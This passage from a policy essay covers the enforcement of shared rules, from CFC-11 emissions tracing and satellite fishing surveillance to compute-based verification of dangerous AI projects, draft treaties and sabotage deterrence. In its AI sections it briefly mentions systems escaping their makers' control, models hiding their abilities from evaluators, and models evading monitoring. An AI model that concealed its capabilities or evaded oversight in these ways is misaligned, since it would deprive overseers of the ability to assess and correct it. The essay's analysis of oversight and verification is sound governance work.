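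These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but more recent experiments have also found that AI agents respond oddly to punishment. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eight of eleven models made first-round contributions similar to those of humans. But allowing punishment, which raises contributions in human groups, lowered them in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. Contributions also fell furthest in the models that punished most, with a correlation of −0.84. Falling contributions could have provoked the punishment, but the drop in four models when punishment was allowed suggests that punishment caused some of the decline.

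*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that punishment didn't increase cooperation at any model size tested. The models didn't seem to retaliate either, since how much punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to how much it dealt out in the next. A coalition of such agents would avoid the blind revenge Ostrom saw, but the agents didn't learn to contribute from being punished.

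All these experiments test what models do when they haven't been told to enforce anything. A coalition could tell its AI systems to monitor a fishery and report violations, and they might do it well. The results are more worrying for a plan that relies on many AI agents to police each other without being told to, as people in a village often do.

### How scientists caught a banned gas

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, which protects everyone from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, banned its production from 2010.

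Scientists can check the ban on CFC-11 by measuring the atmosphere, without visiting a factory. The atmosphere holds roughly 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and breaks down about 2% of it a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If measurements show the total falling by only 30,000 tonnes in a year, about 70,000 tonnes must have entered the air. Some of this is legal, because old foam leaks it for decades, but those leaks should gradually decline.

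In 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling more slowly since 2013, probably because someone was making it again. They took their measurements in remote places where the air is well mixed, so they could estimate global emissions but couldn't tell exactly where the gas came from.

Two stations closer to the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, helped narrow down its location because they sometimes receive air that has just passed over eastern China. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution would travel, then looked for the sources that best fitted the measurements. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, more than double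 the earlier level. The increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody could trace the rest as precisely, because many regions have no station downwind.

China's government then cracked down on production. According to Science News, global emissions averaged 69,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2018 and fell to about 52,000 in 2019, close to their level before the rise. Montzka said in Inside Climate News's *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* that his team had "raised a red flag" and had since seen big changes.

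Some of the decline in CFC-11 production may have come before the public alarm. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, also measured chemicals associated with making CFC-11. These fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining during 2017 and 2018. Park and colleagues still think that prompt reporting, followed by action from industry and government in China, may have helped to prevent a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

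Enforcement couldn't undo all of the damage. By one estimate, products in eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013. The upper figure equals 16 years of the extra emissions, and much of the stored CFC-11 will eventually leak.

CFC-11 was unusually easy to police. The gas has no natural source, so any unexplained amount is suspicious, and it stays in the air long enough for distant stations to measure it. Factories can't move away as ships can, and the government could close them. The people running them wanted cheaper foam and didn't want to destroy the ozone layer, so ordinary penalties of the kind Becker analysed could work on them. Even so, the first public report came five years after the rise began, which is as long as it took for the fish to disappear in the lake example.

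### Fishing in protected waters

Ostrom and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Commons* that resources that are hard to measure, such as fish stocks, are hard to manage at any scale. Fishing boats are also hard to monitor. Many large vessels carry a transmitter that broadcasts their position, but a crew can switch it off or send a false location. Satellites with radar can detect a ship with no working transmitter, even at night or through cloud, but they often miss small boats and don't watch any one place continuously.

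Two studies published on the same day in July 2025 used satellites to look for industrial fishing in marine protected areas, and their main findings seem to contradict each other. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres when a satellite passed over, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) reports industrial fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024. Public tracking systems had missed 67% of the vessels detected, and 80% in areas under the strictest management category.

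Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. Raynor's team looked only at areas that ban industrial fishing, while many of the coastal areas in the other study allow it. A large area can also have some fishing but very few boats per square kilometre, so both results could easily be true.

The effect of the bans is harder to measure. Seguin and colleagues found that a protected area's size and remoteness explained the amount of fishing there better than its management category did. Governments may have put some of the strictest reserves where few boats wanted to fish anyway. If so, the ninefold difference exaggerates the effect of enforcement. Seguin and colleagues want governments to protect waters under heavy pressure as well, according to the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* (2025).

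Better detection could make the bans more effective. The Nature Conservancy's *Strictly Protected Marine Areas Can Effectively Deter Most Industrial Fishing* describes a deterrent effect: crews have less reason to fish illegally when they are more likely to be seen. The ecological economist Jennifer Raynor suggests in UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* that countries that can't afford their own monitoring can get satellite data from non-profit groups such as Global Fishing Watch. But a radar image doesn't show who owns a ship, and somebody still has to reach the vessel or identify it when it returns to port. Ships also move, unlike the factories that the CFC-11 investigators had to find, so a vessel may be gone if a patrol arrives a day late.

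### The cosmic commons

Distance causes much greater delays in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson analyses an extreme case in which colonists send probes, or "seeds", to the resources around other stars. Each successful seed grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled systems, so each system belongs to whoever gets there first.

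The colonists may start with many different aims, but those who stop to enjoy a star system fall behind. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are those who keep moving outwards as fast as they can sustain. They are much like Carlsmith's locusts, except that Hanson doesn't need to assume that anyone wanted waste. Selection produces waste as long as colonists' values vary or can change, and colonies are free to act on them.

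The result is extremely wasteful. At a stable frontier, a colony turns its resources into a huge number of seeds, and on average only one survives to found another colony. If more survived, colonists could give up some growth to go faster, and those who did would become the new frontier. Colonies would also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the risk at every point along the way lets one in a million survive, so a colony would use up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

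Hanson thinks the colonists would seek resources that support rapid growth and might leave behind those that take a long time to exploit, as a wildfire burns kindling but leaves thick trunks. He suggests this could explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight even if colonists once passed this way. But slower colonists might follow and use what the first wave left. At 79% of its speed, they would cover about half the volume in the same time, because volume grows with the cube of distance (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

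Hanson acknowledges that his model treats technology as fixed and space as roughly uniform, and leaves coordination between colonies for later work. Its conclusions also depend on there being many generations of colonies. *Space races* argues that colonists could instead send probes over very long distances, with limited resources and in only a few generations. Selection would then have less time to favour the fastest. In an online exchange about Hanson's paper, Wei Dai asked whether competing regions might race only at their borders and leave their interiors almost untouched. Hanson (1998) doubted that this would last long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

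Property rights could prevent the race, but they would be hard to enforce once the seeds had left. Suppose a rival launches a seed at 90% of the speed of light, and the coalition sends a ship after it ten years later at 99%. The ship catches up after 100 years, 99 light-years from home. If the rival's seed also travels at 99% of the speed of light, even a pursuer moving at the speed of light would travel 990 light-years before catching it.

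Punishing the colony afterwards is no easier. If the colony is 100 light-years away and breaks a rule, the coalition learns of it 100 years later, and a ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light takes another 111 years to arrive. A colony that grew by 2% a year would be about 65 times larger by then.

Enforceable property rights would therefore need guards already in place. The coalition could inspect every launch site and block any seed that lacks controls on what it may do when it arrives. Or it could send its own small probes ahead to claim each star system and defend it against later arrivals. The claims would hold only if defence took few resources, because a probe that needed a large army behind it would force the coalition into the wasteful race it was trying to prevent. The coalition would also have to agree in advance on who gets which systems, or its own members would have a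 reason to ignore the claims.

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Inspecting launches is most practical while everyone still lives around one star. After that, every colony is a possible launch site, and each has to enforce the rules on itself long after the people who agreed to them have died.

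## Detecting dangerous AI projects

The dangerous gamble that AI safety researchers discuss most is building an AI system that its makers cannot control. The makers might build it anyway because it could earn a fortune or win a war if it happened to do what they wanted. A coalition that wants to stop them has to detect the project early, since it may be unable to recall a system that has escaped.

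Developers build a modern AI model in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the model learns to predict text. They then train it further to write code or act as an assistant, often using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Both stages take a huge amount of arithmetic, and most plans for catching a dangerous project involve monitoring the computers that do it.

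### Why monitors would count chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute (the computing power used to train or run AI systems). Someone can carry data and algorithms out of a building on a memory stick, but not a hall full of chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes compute easier to control than the other two. Chips designed for AI also far outperform ordinary ones, and only a few companies can make the best AI chips.

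A large project is hard to hide. A high-end AI chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, of which a training run might use 40%. At that rate, one chip does about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The chips and their cooling would draw about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

Monitors could look for data centres or track chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips. Several small data centres can increasingly train one model together, and a determined government may be able to hide a building, but every advanced chip passes through a narrow supply chain before it reaches a data centre.

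*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even perfect proof that a model took fewer than a given number of operations would not show whether the model is dangerous. The coalition can still use the count to decide where to look.

### From registries to whistleblowers

Verification is how the parties to a rule check that the others are keeping it. According to Baker and colleagues, monitors have to confirm both that declared chips are doing what their owners say and that nobody has undeclared chips doing something else.

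The simplest step is a registry. Chip makers report what they sell, owners declare what chips they have and where, and monitors compare the two lists. This would show who could run a large project, but not who is running one. Governments could start registering new chips now, although they would have to find the ones already sold. A registry would also expose how much computing power a country has and how quickly it could use that power for military purposes.

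Inspectors can check the registry by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. During visits, inspectors also see the layout of the building and may learn who works there.

A chip could also report its own location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. The delay would limit how far the chip could be from each server. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This exposes little, since nobody has to enter the building where the chip is kept. But each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and current chips may not protect that key from a government with time and money.

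Inspectors need to know what the chips are being used for as well as where they are. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check. Security features inside the chips could record their activity. Devices on the network cables could compare the data passing between chips with the work the owner has declared. Sensors could measure things like power use to show whether the chips are doing more than the declared work. Checks inside the chip could be the most precise, but they depend on trusting the manufacturer and might require replacing old chips. Engineers could add some of the external devices to existing chips, but much of this technology has yet to be built or tested against a serious opponent.

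A cruder approach is to make forbidden work impractical. Training a large model requires chips to exchange vast amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group could still serve customers but would be nearly useless for a large joint training run. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising because inspectors would not need to see any code. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more cautious about checking that chips are only serving users. It identifies no prototype good enough to slow training substantially with today's algorithms, and leaves open whether a quick version is feasible.

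For stronger evidence, a developer could keep a detailed record of a training run, including copies of the weights at regular intervals. A verifier would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations and check whether the results match the record. If the developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, checking 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding a false one.

The verifier would also compare the chip-hours in the records with the total available. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the records account for all but 3% of them, the remaining 216,000 would be enough for about 3 × 10^23 operations. How useful the records are therefore depends on how little computation a dangerous project could need.

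These records would expose a company's code, data and AI model, which are its most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly checked data centre that could repeat the calculations and release only the verdict. No such centre exists, and each side would have to be confident that the other had not tampered with it.

Intelligence agencies already photograph construction sites, intercept messages and recruit spies, all without the other side's permission. Satellite pictures may reveal a power station beside a windowless building, but not what the chips inside are calculating. A state that relies on spying also has no agreed limit on what it collects, so the country it watches has reason to fear the worst.

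People who work on a project can report things that counting chips would not reveal, such as managers ignoring a failed safety test. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and close to ready, but think their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 87%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. A company that hands more of its research to AI agents therefore reduces the number of people who might report it.

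Interviews and whistleblower reports can expose anything an employee knows, including legitimate secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, confidential reporting channels to limit this risk. Whistleblowers are harder to protect when their employer is the government.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of detection: checks inside chips, network devices, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, all six would catch about 95%. The three that rely on people, which are the closest to ready, would catch about 78%. Both figures would be lower if the layers shared a weakness, such as a frightened workforce, which would undermine both whistleblowing and interviews. Even 95% would be too low for the repeated, independent gambles considered earlier, where the coalition had to stop at least 99 in 100 attempts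 to have a 90% chance of survival.

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate assumes difficult conditions, in which algorithms improve quickly, training spreads across many sites and militaries use AI for secret work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support the development of verification tools.

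### Transparency against security

Technical progress will not be enough if governments refuse to let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement to limit them would leave everyone richer. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Letting inspectors go anywhere could remove that fear, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors would also learn things useful in a war.

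In their model, a state keeps an agreement only if cheating is likely enough to come to light. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 to attempt, has a 5% chance of success in each period, and is worth 100 if it succeeds. The state loses a reward of 10 if the other side finds out, which always happens once the weapon exists. If inspectors detect an unfinished programme with probability τ, and we ignore the difference between present and future gains, the state complies when

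10 × (0.05 + 0.95τ) ≥ 0.05 × 100 − 1.

This requires τ to be at least 37%. If the weapon were worth 200, τ would have to be at least 89%. A more decisive weapon therefore requires much closer inspection.

But inspectors can also see too much for an agreement to hold. As they see more, their own government learns more about the other side's weaknesses, until it would do better to attack or build up its forces than to keep the agreement. If that point comes at 60%, the states can agree about the first weapon but not the second. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

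The great powers limited large warships between the world wars because battleships took years to build and anyone could see them under construction. They failed to limit air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so verification would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want them to discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was helping people who hoped to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Baker and colleagues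 suggest that monitors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate with AI verification. Cheats could then no longer avoid a finding against them by refusing, but a government with no forbidden weapons may also refuse, as Iraq did.

The trade-off also affected the negotiations for a nuclear test ban in 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Visits that reassured one side would also give it a chance to spy on the other. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not the recommendations of technical experts.

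As a rough calculation, suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year, and inspectors picked some at random and always recognised a test when they visited one. If only one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If ten were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be about 50% and 81%. The extra inspections would have made it much easier to detect a testing programme, but neither number was likely to catch a single test. The governments also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

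An agreement without inspections can be worse than a narrow one. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts, had no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other governments had suspicions, but defectors exposed the programme, starting with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons and saw little military use for them, which may explain why it did not insist on stronger checks.

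The convention still has no standing system of verification, according to INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*. This is partly because of the equipment that inspectors would have to check. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the chances of controlling its military ones. Daley uses this work to compare missile silos, which are conspicuous and have no other purpose, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons in factories full of commercial secrets.

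AI falls somewhere in between. A large data centre is as visible as a missile silo, but it may serve customers, run scientific experiments and analyse intelligence on the same day. The Soviet case also suggests that relying on whistleblowers alone is risky. Many people knew about the programme, but more than a decade passed before one of them reached the West and talked.

Better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors should be able to visit any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not tolerate such visits itself. The two countries later agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles after narrowing the inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the forbidden type without revealing details of the permitted ones.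 Similarly, a data centre could report whether an AI training run complied with the rules without revealing anything else about it.

Daley doubts that this will be as easy for AI. A series of innocent-looking reports about chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or when its equipment fails, and better AI would make such inferences easier. The inspected country might then share less, which would leave the other side with more doubt and lead it to demand more. He recommends that both countries test their methods together before they negotiate, measuring what each method detects and what it leaks. Seismologists did this for about two decades before the comprehensive test ban of 1996, but AI developers won't have that long.

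AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors working beside laboratory staff, questioning them and using AI agents to search company records. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible at sites the inspectors know about, but governments refused this kind of access in the 1930s and early 1980s. Such inspections seem more realistic between companies in one country than between China and the United States.

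### How quickly training runs shrink

Monitors who count chips also have to detect smaller and smaller training runs, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26/6³, or about 5 × 10^23, in three years.

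Other estimates vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for matching an existing capability, compared with about threefold in earlier work by Ho and colleagues. A commenter objects that the high figures rely on models trained with wasteful use of compute, which makes the later improvement look larger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the core learning algorithms have improved by only about 30% a year since 2018, a figure that excludes other gains such as better training data.

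The table applies each rate to a capability that initially needs 10^26 operations. The last column shows when 2,000 high-end chips could complete the run in 90 days. Baker and colleagues' methods cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a run of this size is near the bottom of their range.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed for 90 days | Time until 2,000 chips are enough |
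|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 5 × 10^25 | 15,000 | 11 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 5 × 10^23 | 150 | 1.5 years |
| 16 times | 2 × 10^22 | 8 | 1 year |
| 60 times | 5 × 10^20 | 1 | 8 months |

The lower rows probably exaggerate what a small project could do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times more efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore not hold for projects with only a few chips. On the other hand, the table ignores improvements in chips.

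Evidence from the leading companies suggests that a threshold based on training compute would already miss some advanced models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken under 10^26 operations to train. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A treaty using the same threshold would have missed most of these Claude models.

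*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic discoveries, on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumes, secret projects could catch up sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models but perhaps not the strongest. He guesses that one of these took 3 × 10^26 operations and that recent improvements would reduce this to about 10^26. If only models at that level are dangerous, monitors would still have something large to look for, at least for now.

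Nesov's reply seems right about the present, but it adds little time. If the first dangerous model takes ten times as many operations as assumed in the table, a sixfold yearly improvement cancels the difference in about 15 months. For the same reason, monitors would have to detect projects a sixth as large to gain one extra year, which would mean watching many more companies and universities.

### Smuggled chips

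A registry misses any chip that leaves the legal market. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is itself a problem for a registry meant to track where chips are.

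Most smuggled chips probably end up scattered among many buyers. But if a tenth of the 140,000 chips went to one project and were as fast as those in the earlier example, they could perform 10^26 operations in about seven months. Once efficiency gains reduced the requirement to 5 × 10^23 operations, a project would need only about 140 of the smuggled chips for 90 days.

Stricter controls on new chips would help, since old ones wear out and become outdated. Scher and Thiergart want governments to start securing the supply chain early, and to concentrate chips in fewer countries so that fewer governments have to cooperate. However, concentrating chips would give the countries that hold them a great deal of power over the rest.

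### What monitors could watch instead

On these figures, counting chips could give useful warning of the largest projects while the most capable models need tens of thousands of chips. For any particular capability, the warning would probably last one to three years after the first developer reached it. Harack and colleagues expect the full system to need five years of preparation, which is longer than that. At a sixfold yearly gain, a capability that needs 10^26 operations when the work begins would need only about four chips for 90 days when the system was ready.

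The coalition could gain time by slowing the improvements themselves. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing and publish how they divide it. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. In Greenblatt's model, this would slow progress by about 42% if the amount of labour stayed the same. If every developer did this, a sixfold yearly gain would fall to just under threefold, and it would take about two years and eight months, instead of a year and a half, before the run in the table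 could fit on 2,000 chips.

Labour is unlikely to stay the same, because AI agents do a growing share of the research. The accounts would also be imprecise. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. For a company with a million high-end chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. Such auditing could therefore slow an industry down, but it couldn't guarantee that nobody had trained a particular model.

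OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike a limit on operations, this would automatically account for more efficient pretraining. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his example of three Claude models with nearly identical losses, which scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. He also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which might make models less safe.

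Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could build a highly capable model that did badly on the test. They still think such a limit would be worth having alongside others.

Anthropic would prefer to combine several measures of what finished models can do, including whether they can evade monitoring. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Independent evaluators inside the company would check the figures. These measures track the danger more directly than a count of operations does. But a company can have commercial reasons for preferring one measure to another, and evaluators may struggle to tell whether a capable model is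 hiding its abilities.

All of these replacements work only on developers that admit they are building AI. They could restrain the careless and mistaken companies discussed earlier, many of which would accept a rule that also bound their competitors. But they would not reveal a group training a dangerous model on 150 smuggled chips. To find that group, the coalition would need an informer, a lucky piece of intelligence or much closer monitoring of individuals. Its best chance of not having to depend on these methods is to use the years when dangerous projects are still large to prepare defences that work against projects it never detects.

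## Treaties, sanctions and sabotage

Once a forbidden AI project has been found, someone still has to persuade its owners to give it up or take it away from them, and the owners may be a government with nuclear weapons. The members of a coalition could agree on penalties in advance by treaty. Rival powers could threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Or the countries that make the best AI chips could refuse to supply anyone who won't follow the rules.

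### A treaty with agreed penalties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, has published a detailed draft of such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades.

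The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. Developers may keep using their existing models, but may train them further with no more than 10^23 operations. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The American reporting threshold of 2023 was a hundred times higher than the draft's limit.

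Members would have 120 days to bring every large group of chips under monitoring in declared buildings. A group is large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24, so breaking the main rule with a small, unmonitored group would be slow.

The draft also bans research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they assume the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. If that continued, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, by which point governments would have to monitor home computers.

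A member that suspects another of cheating can demand that it explain itself within five days. It can also request a surprise inspection, which gives the suspected country 24 hours to open the site. But an executive council, initially just the United States and China, has to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, though no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both governments gather their own intelligence and letting any member act on credible evidence.

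If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, or immediately in an emergency, members may take "Protective Actions", such as hacking the project, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. The attacker must publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

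Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stay out, and may attack those countries' projects on the same grounds as a member's. Before leaving, a member must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think the rules must cover everyone because a pause by a few would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China stopped together, someone else would catch up in a couple of years.

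These rules would be most useful against a company or a small country. A government that doesn't believe its project is dangerous would probably treat the bombing of its data centre as an act of war, even if it had signed the treaty, and a nuclear power could respond accordingly. The legal case is weaker still against countries that never signed. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article covers responses to an armed attack.

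Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their draft agreement. The world would go without the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and AI companies and their investors would lose money. Governments could misuse the monitoring. A member could also break out of the agreement quickly, because the draft lets existing chips keep running. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay a cheat by a decade or more, but it would also deprive everyone of today's AI.

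They accept all this because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. By the earlier arithmetic, removing that risk would be worth up to 10% of the coalition's resources, and a treaty that removed only part of it would be worth less. No government has yet shown it is willing to sign.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a scheme that could start without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang now runs AI at Meta. They call the scheme mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side dared attack because the other could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

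If only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that could defeat every other state, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear arsenals. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. They would therefore want to sabotage the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that they could do so today, because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply of chips is fragile. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to race.

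The sabotage would escalate in steps, each giving the other side a chance to back down. A worried state might secretly spoil training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney adds more extreme possibilities, including a high-altitude nuclear explosion to destroy electronics across a continent, but considers these much less likely than cyberattacks.

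The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because in a nuclear stand-off waiting is fairly safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the condition for a first strike. This 2025 model has a state that disarms its enemy with probability π and gains V if it succeeds. It suffers damage D if it fails, and pays I for the attempt either way. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than

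(I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

If D is 100, I is 1 and π is 10%, the prize must be worth more than 910. A more destructive war would raise that figure. In a race to build human-level AI, though, waiting doesn't keep a state safe, since its rival may cause the catastrophe anyway, and whoever comes second may be unable to retaliate. The danger therefore discourages racing much less.

Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered comparisons of this kind by pointing out that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the worried state attacks the project before it is complete. A state that holds back would then have some way to protect itself, provided it knows when to attack.

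In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford objects that an AI race has no line as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems designing their successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that companies will approach this point gradually, as AI takes over more of their research, and that a state that waits for them to reach it may have too little time left to act. Developers can't reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and foreign spies would know even less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also questions how much rivals can see.

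According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections leave months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also think deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. This example is only partly reassuring, because a national blackout would be obvious within seconds, while a state watching an AI company might have to work out whether people still did a fifth of the research or a twentieth.

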